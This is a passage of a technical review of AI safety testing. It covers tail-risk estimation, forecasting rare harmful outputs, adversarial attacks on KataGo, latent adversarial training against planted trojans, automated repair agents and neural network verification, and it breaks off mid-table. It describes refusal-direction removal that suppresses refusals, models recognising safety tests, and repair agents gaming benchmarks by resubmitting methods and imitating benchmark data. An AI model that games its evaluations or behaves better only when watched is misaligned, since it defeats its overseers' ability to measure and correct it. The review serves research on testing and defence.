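A chatbot usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt may get a thousand safe replies and then a harmful one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five safety-trained open models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled replies to each request, 74.0% drew at least one harmful reply. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

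Mistakes by the grading model may partly explain these increases. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, these mistakes alone would put 63% of the requests in the harmful group. Olmo's result suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least on Olmo's replies.

Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling to reduce the number of replies needed. They made an unsafe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations, generated replies from that version, and weighted each reply by how much more or less likely the original model was to produce it. Their estimates matched those from 10,000 ordinary replies but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests that produced no harmful ordinary replies, so it is weakest for the rarest failures. The method also requires access to the model's weights.

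A low estimate for one prompt may not hold for another with the same meaning. Angell and colleagues used another language model to write 25 rewordings of each request. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. An assessor who tests each request in only one wording can therefore miss most of the risk.

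### Estimating a probability without finding a failure

Importance sampling works only if the biased tests produce failures. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares it with a method that can work without observed failures. Suppose a model gives a rare output only when two internal quantities are both high. In 1,000 runs, the first is high three times and the second twice, but never in the same run, so the output never appears. If the two are independent, its probability can still be estimated as 0.003 × 0.002, or 6 in a million.

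Wu and Hilton's version splits the model's last internal vector into two uncorrelated parts and combines every first part with every second part, so 65,536 runs give about 4.3 billion combinations. They tested it on models with one, two and four layers and on eight kinds of random input, such as strings of Spanish words. Each method had to estimate how often a particular token would be the model's top prediction, using only 65,536 runs of the model. Wu and Hilton chose tokens with true probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples.

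Importance sampling was the more accurate method, and both did better than naive sampling. But in some cases no search can work. If a model returned a cryptographic hash of its input, nobody could find an input that gives a chosen hash, even though the probability of getting that hash is easy to calculate by treating the output as random.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, used the same models and inputs. They point out that Wu and Hilton had adjusted every method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know for a deployed system. Without this adjustment, importance sampling often gave an estimate of zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. The recombination method's estimates weren't zero but were too high, especially for the rarest tokens, because uncorrelated parts aren't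 necessarily independent.

Their own method, a form of multilevel splitting, reaches a rare event in stages. It starts with a population of internal vectors, keeps those closest to producing the token, makes slightly altered copies, and repeats with a stricter standard. If a tenth survive each of six rounds, the estimate is one in a million. This method was less biased than recombination, but its errors varied more from token to token. Some estimates were far too low because the assumed distribution of internal vectors didn't match the real one. When Parulekar and Liu penalised underestimates heavily, recombination scored better, so a safety assessor may prefer it despite its bias.

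All these results are for single tokens in tiny models. Wu and Hilton acknowledge that the failures people worry about usually involve long outputs or actions in the world.

### Forecasting from near misses

A deployed model may receive a million times as many prompts as its developers tested, so, as in Christiano's argument, failures too rare to appear in testing can still appear in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast them from the prompts that came closest to failing. They measure a prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a random reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. They convert it to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), and fit the line

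log(share of prompts that score above ψ) = aψ + b

to the ten highest scores. Extending the line gives the score to expect from the worst prompt in a larger set.

Suppose that 1 prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, as prompts become ten times rarer. In a straight-line extrapolation, it falls by a third again with each further factor of ten, to 2.67, 1.78 and then 1.19. The worst of a million prompts should therefore elicit the behaviour in about 6.5% of replies, although the worst of the 1,000 tested did so in only 1 in 10,000.

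Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested them on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base models. To save computation, they mostly measured each prompt's probability of producing one specific harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest such probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

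Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sizes, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high.

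Risk depends on all the prompts a model receives, not only the worst one. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting a harmful reply, the chance of at least one such reply is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk from 1,000 prompts, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude.

In a later test on real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum (*Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, 2026) forecast the highest probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters.

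One cause they describe is a kind of prompt too rare to appear in the test set. If such prompts make up 0.32% of the total, a sample of 44 has an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes only the common prompts. The forecast can also be wrong if the scores don't follow a straight line. When they do, the method tends to forecast slightly too high, so this bias doesn't explain the low forecasts for toxic prompts.

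Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst failures easier to forecast. In a game in which a small model guards a password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. But training on a risk score can also make the score a worse measure of risk, for example if the model learns to reveal the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore recommend checking the trained model with measurements not used in training.

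### Counting findings that occurred only once

When a search does find something, how often its findings repeat is evidence of how much it has missed. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next test will reveal a new kind of finding as

f₁/n,

where n is the number of tests and f₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. If 10,000 tests reveal 40 kinds of failure and 12 of them occurred once, the estimate is 0.12%. To see why, remove one of the 10,000 tests at random. Its finding would be new to the other 9,999 only if it was one of those 12.

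Böhme applied this method to fuzzing, in which a program runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs. *STADS* (2018) compares software testing to a biologist's survey of species, where a species might be a path that an input takes through the code. The probability of discovering a new species is used to estimate residual risk. A simpler estimate, based only on how long the latest discovery took, was unreliable and generally too high.

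If each species is a kind of failure, f₁ is zero for a search that found no failures, and the estimate is an uninformative 0%. It helps to count kinds of harmless behaviour as species too. Suppose an assessor sorts 10,000 random conversations with a chatbot into kinds of behaviour, and 30 kinds occur once. The next conversation then has about a 0.3% chance of showing a new kind of behaviour. Its chance of showing a new kind of failure is no higher, provided that none of the assessor's categories includes both failures and harmless behaviour.

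The estimate depends on how finely the assessor divides the categories, because narrower divisions produce more categories that occur only once. It also applies only to further tests of the same sort. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) interprets the estimate as the chance that an attacker finds a vulnerability the assessor missed, if the attacker's resources and fuzzer are no better than the assessor's. An adaptive search changes its choice of tests as it runs, so the calculation needs a separate batch of random tests.

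### Neuron coverage

Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests have run. This is a poor guide for neural networks, because almost any input runs the same code. *DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a network's units that at least one test activates. The 10,000 test images in MNIST activated 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the units in three networks. Later criteria are stricter. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) describes one that divides each unit's range of values into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach.

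High coverage doesn't guarantee that the tests have found the failures. The network y = ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x) has two hidden units, and a single test at x = 0.5 activates both, so coverage is 100%. The output of 1 meets the requirement y > 0.6. But at x = −0.5, the output is 0.5, which violates the requirement.

The experimental evidence on coverage is mostly unfavourable. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared the coverage of many test sets with the number of faults each revealed, and concluded that coverage is not a good indicator of fault detection. In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022) found that searches that try to raise coverage are less effective than gradient-based attacks. However, training on the gradient-based attacks did not repair the defects that the coverage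 searches had found, so the two methods apparently find different failures.

*Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports the opposite for a narrower measure, coverage of critical pathways through a network. In every model it examined, tests that covered more of these pathways failed more often. This supports aiming tests at parts of a network that engineers already suspect, but it is not evidence that a network is safe once tests have activated most of its units. Low coverage can still be a useful warning that the tests are too similar.

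### Statistical certificates for language models

An assessor can turn random testing of a language model into a certificate by stating exactly how to generate the prompts. For example, each prompt might combine one of 500 medical questions with one of 1,000 openings and one of 1,000 closing remarks, all chosen at random. If 12 of 10,000 such prompts get a harmful reply, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the failure rate is 0.06% to 0.21%. Anyone who can query the model and apply the same failure test can check the certificate, which covers only this distribution of prompts.

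A certificate of this kind limits the share of failures, whereas a worst-case certificate rules them out for every input in a set. The example has 500 million possible prompts, so even if none of the 10,000 tests had failed, the limit of 0.03% would allow 150,000 prompts that always get a harmful reply, and an attacker needs only one. Erase-and-check, by contrast, guarantees that if the filter recognises a harmful prompt, it will still be caught with any suffix added, up to the stated length.

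Randomised smoothing also relies on sampling, but it gives a worst-case guarantee. Its 0.1% error probability is the chance that this guarantee is unjustified, not the share of inputs within the certified radius that may fail. A limit on the failure rate over a distribution of inputs is more useful for estimating harm to ordinary customers, who don't search for the worst prompt.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) examines Clopper–Pearson intervals for the probability of harmful output. When no sample is harmful, the lower limit is zero, so the interval can't show whether the model is safe or only rarely harmful. The limits can also jump after a single reply. At 99% confidence, the upper limit is 0.53% after 1,000 harmless replies, but rises to 0.74% if the next reply is harmful. An assessor should fix the number of samples in advance, because checking the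 interval after every reply and stopping when it looks good raises the chance of error above the stated 1%.

### When a stronger search succeeds

When an attack finds no failures, that result applies only to that attack and its budget. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated published defences for language models and found that stronger attacks, adapted to each defence, defeated most of them. The same had happened to defences for image classifiers in 2018. Both results are good reasons to distrust a defence that only its designers have attacked, though neither gives a failure rate for any other system.

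An assessor can measure how good a search is by planting failures for it to find. For example, engineers could train 20 copies of a chatbot to misbehave in response to different triggers and give the search the same budget on each. If it finds 18 of the 20, the assessor can be 95% confident that it would find at least 72% of such failures. Finding nothing in the real chatbot is then fairly good evidence that it has no failure of that kind. If the search finds only 2 of the 20, finding nothing in the real chatbot is almost no evidence. The planted failures have to resemble the ones that matter, and the assessor can only guess whether they do when nobody has anticipated those failures.

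### Models that recognise tests

A language model may behave better in a test than in use because it can tell the two apart. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it suspected it was being tested. Such remarks are evidence that models can recognise some tests, but not that they behave worse elsewhere. A model that makes no such remarks may still have recognised the test.

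Suppose a model recognises a share r of the tests and never fails on those. If n random tests are all clean, the upper limit on its failure rate in real use becomes

(1 − α^(1/n)) / (1 − r).

With r = 0.9, 10,000 clean tests give a limit of about 3 in 1,000 instead of 3 in 10,000. If the model recognises every test, the tests give no limit. More tests of the same kind, importance sampling and forecasts from near misses don't help in that case, because they all rely on the model's behaviour in tests.

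Assessors can make tests harder to recognise by replaying real requests, with customers' permission, instead of inventing scenarios. They can also ask the model to sort a mixture of tests and real conversations. If it does no better than chance, that is some evidence that it can't tell them apart, though a model could hide the ability by answering at random. An agent with tools may recognise a test even when the request is realistic, because an imitation mailbox can contain clues that a real one doesn't.

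Wu and Hilton suggest estimating the probability of catastrophic behaviour over a distribution wide enough to give every possible real input at least a tiny probability. A model that misbehaves only outside tests would then have a small but positive failure rate. A method that works from internal activations might detect that rate without finding an input that triggers the failure. To avoid false alarms, the definition of a catastrophe would have to exclude anything the model might do by accident. The method would also have to estimate extremely small probabilities for long sequences of actions. The methods tested so far make large errors even on single tokens in a four-layer model.

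## Repairing a failure and searching again

When a search finds a failure, engineers usually train the model on the failing inputs with correct outputs. They keep the same inputs as a regression test, a fixed set that they run on every later version, and then search again. The model soon passes the regression test, either because training has removed the cause of the failure or because the model now handles only the examples found.

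Suppose a search finds 400 prompts that make a customer-service chatbot disclose other customers' addresses, and in all of them the user claims to be a courier. Engineers train the chatbot to refuse 300 of these prompts, and it then refuses all 400. Its refusal of the 100 held-back prompts shows that it did not simply memorise the other 300. But it may have learned to refuse users who claim to be couriers rather than to protect addresses, and it may still disclose an address to a user who claims to be a landlord. The engineers can discover this only with new tests, because all 400 prompts involve couriers.

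The loop can go on for years. According to Cullen and colleagues, adversarial training countered single-step gradient attacks on image classifiers, and attackers then moved to multi-step attacks. A defence called defensive distillation countered those, but attackers later broke it.

### An opponent trained against a fixed KataGo

The most thorough public record of repairing failures and searching again concerns KataGo, a program for the board game Go, in which players place stones and capture groups by surrounding them. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search explores what might follow. The number of visits measures how much KataGo searches before each move, and at 64 or more it plays better than any human.

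In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary learned only from its own moves. Its tree search queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to the network's weights. An untrained adversary would never beat KataGo and so would learn little, so it first played early, weak versions, then later versions with more search.

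The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took about 20 GPU-days, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues repaired the weakness with a rule that stops KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all of the next 1,000 games.

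They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program and found a worse failure. This adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, and often falls only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the repaired program without search and 95.7% of 1,052 games against it at 4,096 visits. It still won 72% of 50 games against the original KataGo at 10 million visits, when a single move can take over an hour. Training the adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. The adversary loses to human amateurs, so it must be exploiting a specific weakness rather than playing better Go.

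People can exploit the weakness too. A Go expert on the team studied the adversary's games and then, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. The expert even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other players have used the same attack to beat KataGo and four other strong programs.

### Three defences and the attacks that broke them

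In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, by May 2023 the original adversary won only about 6% of 2,000 games against the new network without search, and none of 50 games at 32 visits. A regression test would have indicated a successful repair. But after another 1,155 GPU-days of training against repaired networks, the adversary won 47% of 400 games at 4,096 visits, again by capturing rings.

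Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later versions of this defence and tried two others. For the first, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo, and repeated this for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer in place of KataGo's convolutional network. A convolutional network combines information from small patches of the board, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

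The table shows the results of new attacks on each defence. The last column includes the training of any earlier network that the adversary started from.

| Defence | New attack | Adversary's win rate | Adversary's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 91% at 512 visits | 6% |
| Training on ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 65% at 4,096 visits, 27% at 65,536 | 13% |
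| Training on ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, developed over the nine rounds | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Ring, from an early adversary | 81% at 512 visits, 4% at 4,096 | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 78% at 65,536 visits | 467% |

No defence withstood a new search. In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops KataGo from recapturing. In February 2024, the developer added positions from both December attacks to KataGo's training, but a new ring attack still won 75% of games against the May version. The last percentage in the table is high only because the transformer was trained for just 563 GPU-days.

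After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a low single-digit percentage of games to the adversaries it had trained against. The new ring attacks differ from the old ones in the ring's size and the shape of the stones inside it. People hardly notice these differences, and an amateur can defend against all the ring attacks by capturing the inner stones first. KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular kinds of ring without learning the general idea.

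The repairs did increase the computing needed for an attack. The original adversary needed 2,223 GPU-days to win 97% of games at 4,096 visits against an unrepaired KataGo, while the adversary from the last of the nine rounds needed 7,337 to win 59%. But the unrepaired KataGo beat the repaired one in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits, so the repairs had weakened its ordinary play. Finding attacks also took 18 times as much computing as training against them, which limited how many kinds of attack the defender could train on.

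The transformer also loses to ring attacks, so convolution cannot be the only cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program plays only opponents that share its blind spots. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) describes a hybrid of convolutional and transformer architectures. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid was more robust than a similar convolutional network on a set of ring positions but still vulnerable.

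In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents wrote attacks and repairs for the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot over eight generations. In the driving study, later attacks targeted the new defences, and some failures persisted. Each machine had only one run, so it is unclear how typical these results are.

### Why nobody could certify KataGo

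A useful certificate would have to prove that no sequence of legal moves by an opponent beats KataGo. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, and Wang and colleagues consider it infeasible to calculate exactly how much the best possible opponent could gain in a game this large. Each of KataGo's moves can also depend on thousands of runs of its network, so a verifier would have to bound all of these runs over a whole game.

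A smaller claim, such as that KataGo's estimate of who is winning stays the same when one stone changes, would be easier to prove but useless. One stone can decide whether a ring survives, so the correct estimate may change too. Go has no equivalent of the tiny pixel changes that should not alter a picture's label. The win rates therefore show that KataGo can lose at least this often, but no proof limits how often a better adversary could win.

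### Training against failures that nobody has found

Training on known failures depends on a search to find them. Latent adversarial training tries to avoid this by changing the numbers inside the network instead of its input. Let f be the network's early layers and g the rest, so that the output for an input x is g(f(x)). Ordinary adversarial training adjusts the weights to minimise

Σ max L(g(f(xᵢ + δᵢ)), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε,

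while the latent version minimises

Σ max L(g(f(xᵢ) + δᵢ), yᵢ), where ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε.

L is the loss, yᵢ is the correct output for input xᵢ, and a gradient search looks for the change δᵢ that maximizes L.

Suppose someone has planted a trojan, a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when a trigger appears, and the trigger is a pair of rare words. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are each 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. A hidden unit computes h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1.5), and the network behaves safely if the score 2 − 6h is positive. With both words, h is 0.5 and the score is −1.

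An attack that starts with one word and can change each input by up to 0.2 can raise x₁ + x₂ only to 1.4, so h stays at 0 and the attack fails. A latent attack that can add up to 0.5 directly to h lowers the score to −1, and it doesn't require knowing the trigger. If training then reduces the weight from 6 to 2, the real trigger gives a score of 1, so it no longer works.

This is a form of the stronger adversary that Christiano proposed. Guarding against internal changes that no real input could produce may reduce accuracy without any benefit.

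In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) implanted eight trojans in each model they tested, then fine-tuned the models on clean data with ordinary adversarial training, latent adversarial training or random internal changes. For the language models, the "ordinary" version changed the numbers that represent each word, because gradient methods cannot directly change the words.

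They ran each method with many settings and plotted a curve of its best trade-offs between robustness and performance on clean data. For classifiers, they measured how much each method increased the area under the curve. The table shows how much more latent training increased this area than ordinary adversarial training did.

| Task | Failures tested | Advantage of latent training |
|---|---|---|
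| Classifying ImageNet pictures | 18 kinds of attack absent from training | 68% |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | Trojans triggered by a patch | 68% |
| Classifying ImageNet pictures | Trojans triggered by a natural feature | 1.5% |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Attacks written by people | 1.1% |
| Detecting descriptions of injuries in text | Trojans | 1.0% |

The advantage was large for two kinds of failure in pictures and tiny for the rest. Casper and colleagues also fine-tuned the chatbot Llama 2 7B on two collections of harmless text. The trojans were the same in both cases, but latent training removed them better with one collection, and ordinary adversarial training removed them better with the other.

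These comparisons probably overstate how well every method works, because the curve includes only the settings that performed best against the supposedly unforeseen failures. Developers who don't know what the failures are can't choose settings that way. The choice of settings matters more for latent training, since Casper and colleagues found that method sensitive to which layer they changed and knew no principled way to set ε.

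Some of the training made unforeseen failures worse. Training the image classifier against small pixel changes made most versions less robust to the other attacks, though some improved. In Llama 2, all three methods strengthened the trojans under some settings, making the model more likely to produce the planted text even though its training data no longer contained the triggers. Testing only for the attacks used in training would have missed both effects.

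In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) examined how latent adversarial training changes the way Llama 2 7B refuses harmful requests. Earlier research had found that refusal in chatbots depends mostly on one direction in their internal activations, and that an attacker with access to the weights can suppress refusals by removing this direction. Abbas and colleagues applied this attack to three versions of the model, calculating the direction separately for each, and tested them on 520 examples.

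| Safety training | Still refused after the attack |
|---|---|
| Standard | 20.4% |
| Ordinary adversarial training | 38.1% |
| Latent adversarial training | 16.9% |

The gap between the standard and latent versions is small enough to be due to chance, but latent training clearly did worse than ordinary adversarial training. After latent training, two directions accounted for about 74% of the difference between the model's reactions to harmful and harmless requests, compared with about 54% in the standard model. Abbas and colleagues had expected latent training to spread refusal over more directions. The direction taken from the latent version was also the most effective for attacking the other two versions.

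This shows that training against some changes in activations need not protect a model against others. It does not contradict Casper and colleagues, who did not claim to protect against attackers who can edit activations. A later variant by Sheshadri and colleagues aims the activation changes at particular harmful behaviours, so developers must name those behaviours first.

### Automated repair of ten named failures

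Language models can now carry out much of the repair loop themselves. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) describes an agent that fine-tunes models to reduce failures such as sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users when they are wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tries a larger version on ten failures, including sycophancy, deception, jailbreaks and invented facts.

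For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained an open model of about 2 to 7 billion parameters for half an hour, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score).

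The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares. The geometric mean of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1 is 0.34, while their ordinary average is 0.47, so a method gained little from doing well on one benchmark if it did poorly on another. An evaluator disqualified any method that clearly reduced the model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

According to Anthropic, the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the failure. Chen and colleagues checked in three ways whether this went beyond the benchmarks that the agents had worked on:

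- They tested each model on a further benchmark for the same failure, which the agents never saw. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model for all ten failures.
- They ran conversations of one, three and five turns with Petri, the auditing program. The repaired models did better in almost every case.
- They applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the improvements remained.

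When agents worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalise, which is good evidence for using several different tests of a failure during repair. But Chen and colleagues checked only for failures that people had already named and could measure, not for unanticipated kinds of bad behaviour. They also did not test whether the repairs survive extensive further training. They acknowledge that agents have nothing to improve without a benchmark for the failure. The study first appeared as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, and the later title makes a narrower claim.

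They also compared the agents with 28 researchers, each of whom had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on one of the failures. The researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. For each of the seven, the agents found a method that beat the best human proposal, taking 6.4 hours on average to do so.

The comparison is uneven because the agents could see their scores and try again, while the researchers could not. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, and picking the best favours lucky measurements. If 150 equally good methods had random errors with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best would look about 8 points better than it was. On deception, Anthropic compares the agents' 85% with the researchers' 20%, but the 20% is the average of the human proposals. Anthropic also says the agents'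 best method was 20% better than the best human proposal, which would put that proposal at roughly 60% to 70%.

The study therefore shows that many cheap attempts with feedback can beat a few expert proposals without it. The researchers could not run experiments, so the study does not show that the agents would beat researchers who could. Five agents working for 48 hours cost about $960 in model fees, plus the cost of the graphics processors, while eight hours of one researcher's time cost up to $1,200.

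A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and in 10 it built training data that imitated a benchmark. Chen and colleagues excluded these attempts, but a monitor can miss some cheating, so any repair by an agent needs tests that the agent cannot see or influence.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 repaired an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The repair closed 65% of the gap in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the released model. Because the repair targeted Petri's scores, they are weaker evidence of general improvement here than in the main study.

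### A retest procedure

An assessor can ask for the following steps after any repair that changes a model's weights.

1. Before training, group the failures by cause and hold out whole groups. If a search found eight kinds of jailbreak, engineers might train on six and test on the other two. Random examples held out from all eight would test only whether the model recognises familiar tricks. Once engineers train on a held-out group, they need a new one.

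2. After training, run the regression tests and the held-out groups, then test ordinary performance and unrelated failures. KataGo became weaker in ordinary play after nine rounds of repair, and some of Llama 2's trojans became stronger.

3. Search the repaired model afresh, with at least the original budget. Old attacks are a poor substitute. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that attacks adapted to each model generally succeeded more often than a fixed set of prompts. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for malicious instructions hidden in the data that an agent reads, repeats its whole search against whatever defence is in place, including a detector trained on its earlier attacks.

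4. Start some searches from the old attacks and others from scratch. In the nine rounds with KataGo, three of the adversaries apparently got stuck, which made the versions they attacked look more robust. The final adversary beat those versions too.

5. Report how often the search succeeds at several budgets. If an attack needed 200 queries before the repair and needs 5,000 now, the repair has made the failure harder to cause but has not removed it.

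6. Renew every certificate and statistical limit that concerns the old weights. The verifier has to run again, a smoothed classifier needs new samples, and limits on the failure rate need new random tests. For a network with a built-in Lipschitz limit, engineers can keep the limit if the training preserved it, but they have to recompute the margins.

The check that blocks payments without an approval on record needs no new proof, because the existing proof holds whatever the model produces. *AutoDojo* found the strongest robustness in two similar defences, CaMeL and ROPE, which restrict where the inputs to an agent's tools may come from instead of trying to recognise malicious text. Where such a restriction is possible, engineers can close off a whole route to failure without finding every attack that uses it.

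## Aircraft collision avoidance examined by proof and by search

Researchers have used both proof and search to examine software that keeps aircraft apart. It was clear from the start that the software must prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. But the first proofs about one prototype did not settle whether it prevented such collisions, and a later analysis found an encounter in which the prototype's advice caused one.

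Large commercial aircraft carry a collision avoidance system, TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has developed a family of successors, ACAS X. ACAS Xa is meant to replace TCAS on piloted aircraft, and ACAS Xu is for drones. Engineers derived the logic of ACAS X by modelling encounters as sequences of chance events and computing which advice best balances the risk of collision against needless alerts.

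All the results below concern two early prototypes, neither of which is the fielded system. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) lists separate performance standards from RTCA, an aviation standards body, for ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu.

### A table replaced by 45 networks

The ACAS Xu prototype looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB. This was too large for onboard computers, so engineers trained neural networks to imitate the table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that such networks performed as well as the table in simulation. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) still describes the system's logic as a set of large tables, and the networks as an earlier attempt to shrink them.

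The most studied version has 45 networks, which together need less than 3 MB. Each has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five numbers as input: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of both. The network scores five possible advisories, and the one with the lowest score is chosen. "Clear of conflict" means that no turn is needed. The other four are a weak turn (1.5 degrees per second) or a strong turn (3 degrees per second), to the left or right.

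The choice of network depends on two further variables: the previous advisory, which has five possible values, and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values from 0 to 100 seconds.

### How Reluplex looks for a violating input

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presents a verifier for proving properties of these networks. The verifier searches for an input that violates a property, using an extension of the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex starts from trial values, some of which break the stated limits, and repairs them one at a time. A ReLU is not linear, so Reluplex treats its input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows them to take values that don't satisfy the ReLU function.

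A small example from the paper shows the procedure. Let y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), with x between 0 and 1. The procedure has to determine whether y can be at least 0.5. The two ReLUs have inputs b₁ = x and b₂ = −x and outputs f₁ and f₂, so y = f₁ + f₂. Every variable starts at 0.

1. The value of y is too small, so Reluplex sets it to 0.5.
2. Now y differs from f₁ + f₂, so Reluplex raises f₁ to 0.5.
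3. Now f₁ differs from ReLU(b₁), so Reluplex raises b₁ to 0.5.
4. Now b₁ differs from x, so Reluplex raises x to 0.5.
5. Now b₂ differs from −x, so Reluplex lowers b₂ to −0.5.

Since ReLU(−0.5) is 0, which is the value of f₂, everything agrees and x = 0.5 is a solution.

If the question were whether y can reach 1.2, Reluplex could answer it from the variables' limits alone. When x is between 0 and 1, b₂ is never positive, so f₂ is 0. Since f₁ is at most 1, y is also at most 1 and cannot reach 1.2.

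In harder cases, the repairs can repeat without reaching a solution. After five repairs to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem on the sign of that ReLU's input, as in branch and bound. Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs tightened the limits enough to determine the sign of every other ReLU's input.

Reluplex was compared with five general-purpose solvers on eight simple questions about two of the networks, with a limit of four hours per question. Reluplex answered all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. The best of the other solvers answered three, and two answered none.

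### Ten properties of the prototype

The table gives the results for the ten properties. The times are totals over all the networks tested, excluding runs that reached the time limit.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Held on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours |
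| 2 | In the same situations, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held on 1, failed on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3 | If the intruder is straight ahead and approaching, the network advises a turn | 42 | Held on all | 7.8 hours |
| 4 | If the intruder is straight ahead and flying away more slowly than the drone, the network advises a turn | 42 | Held on all | 3.5 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5.4 hours |
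| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advice is "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
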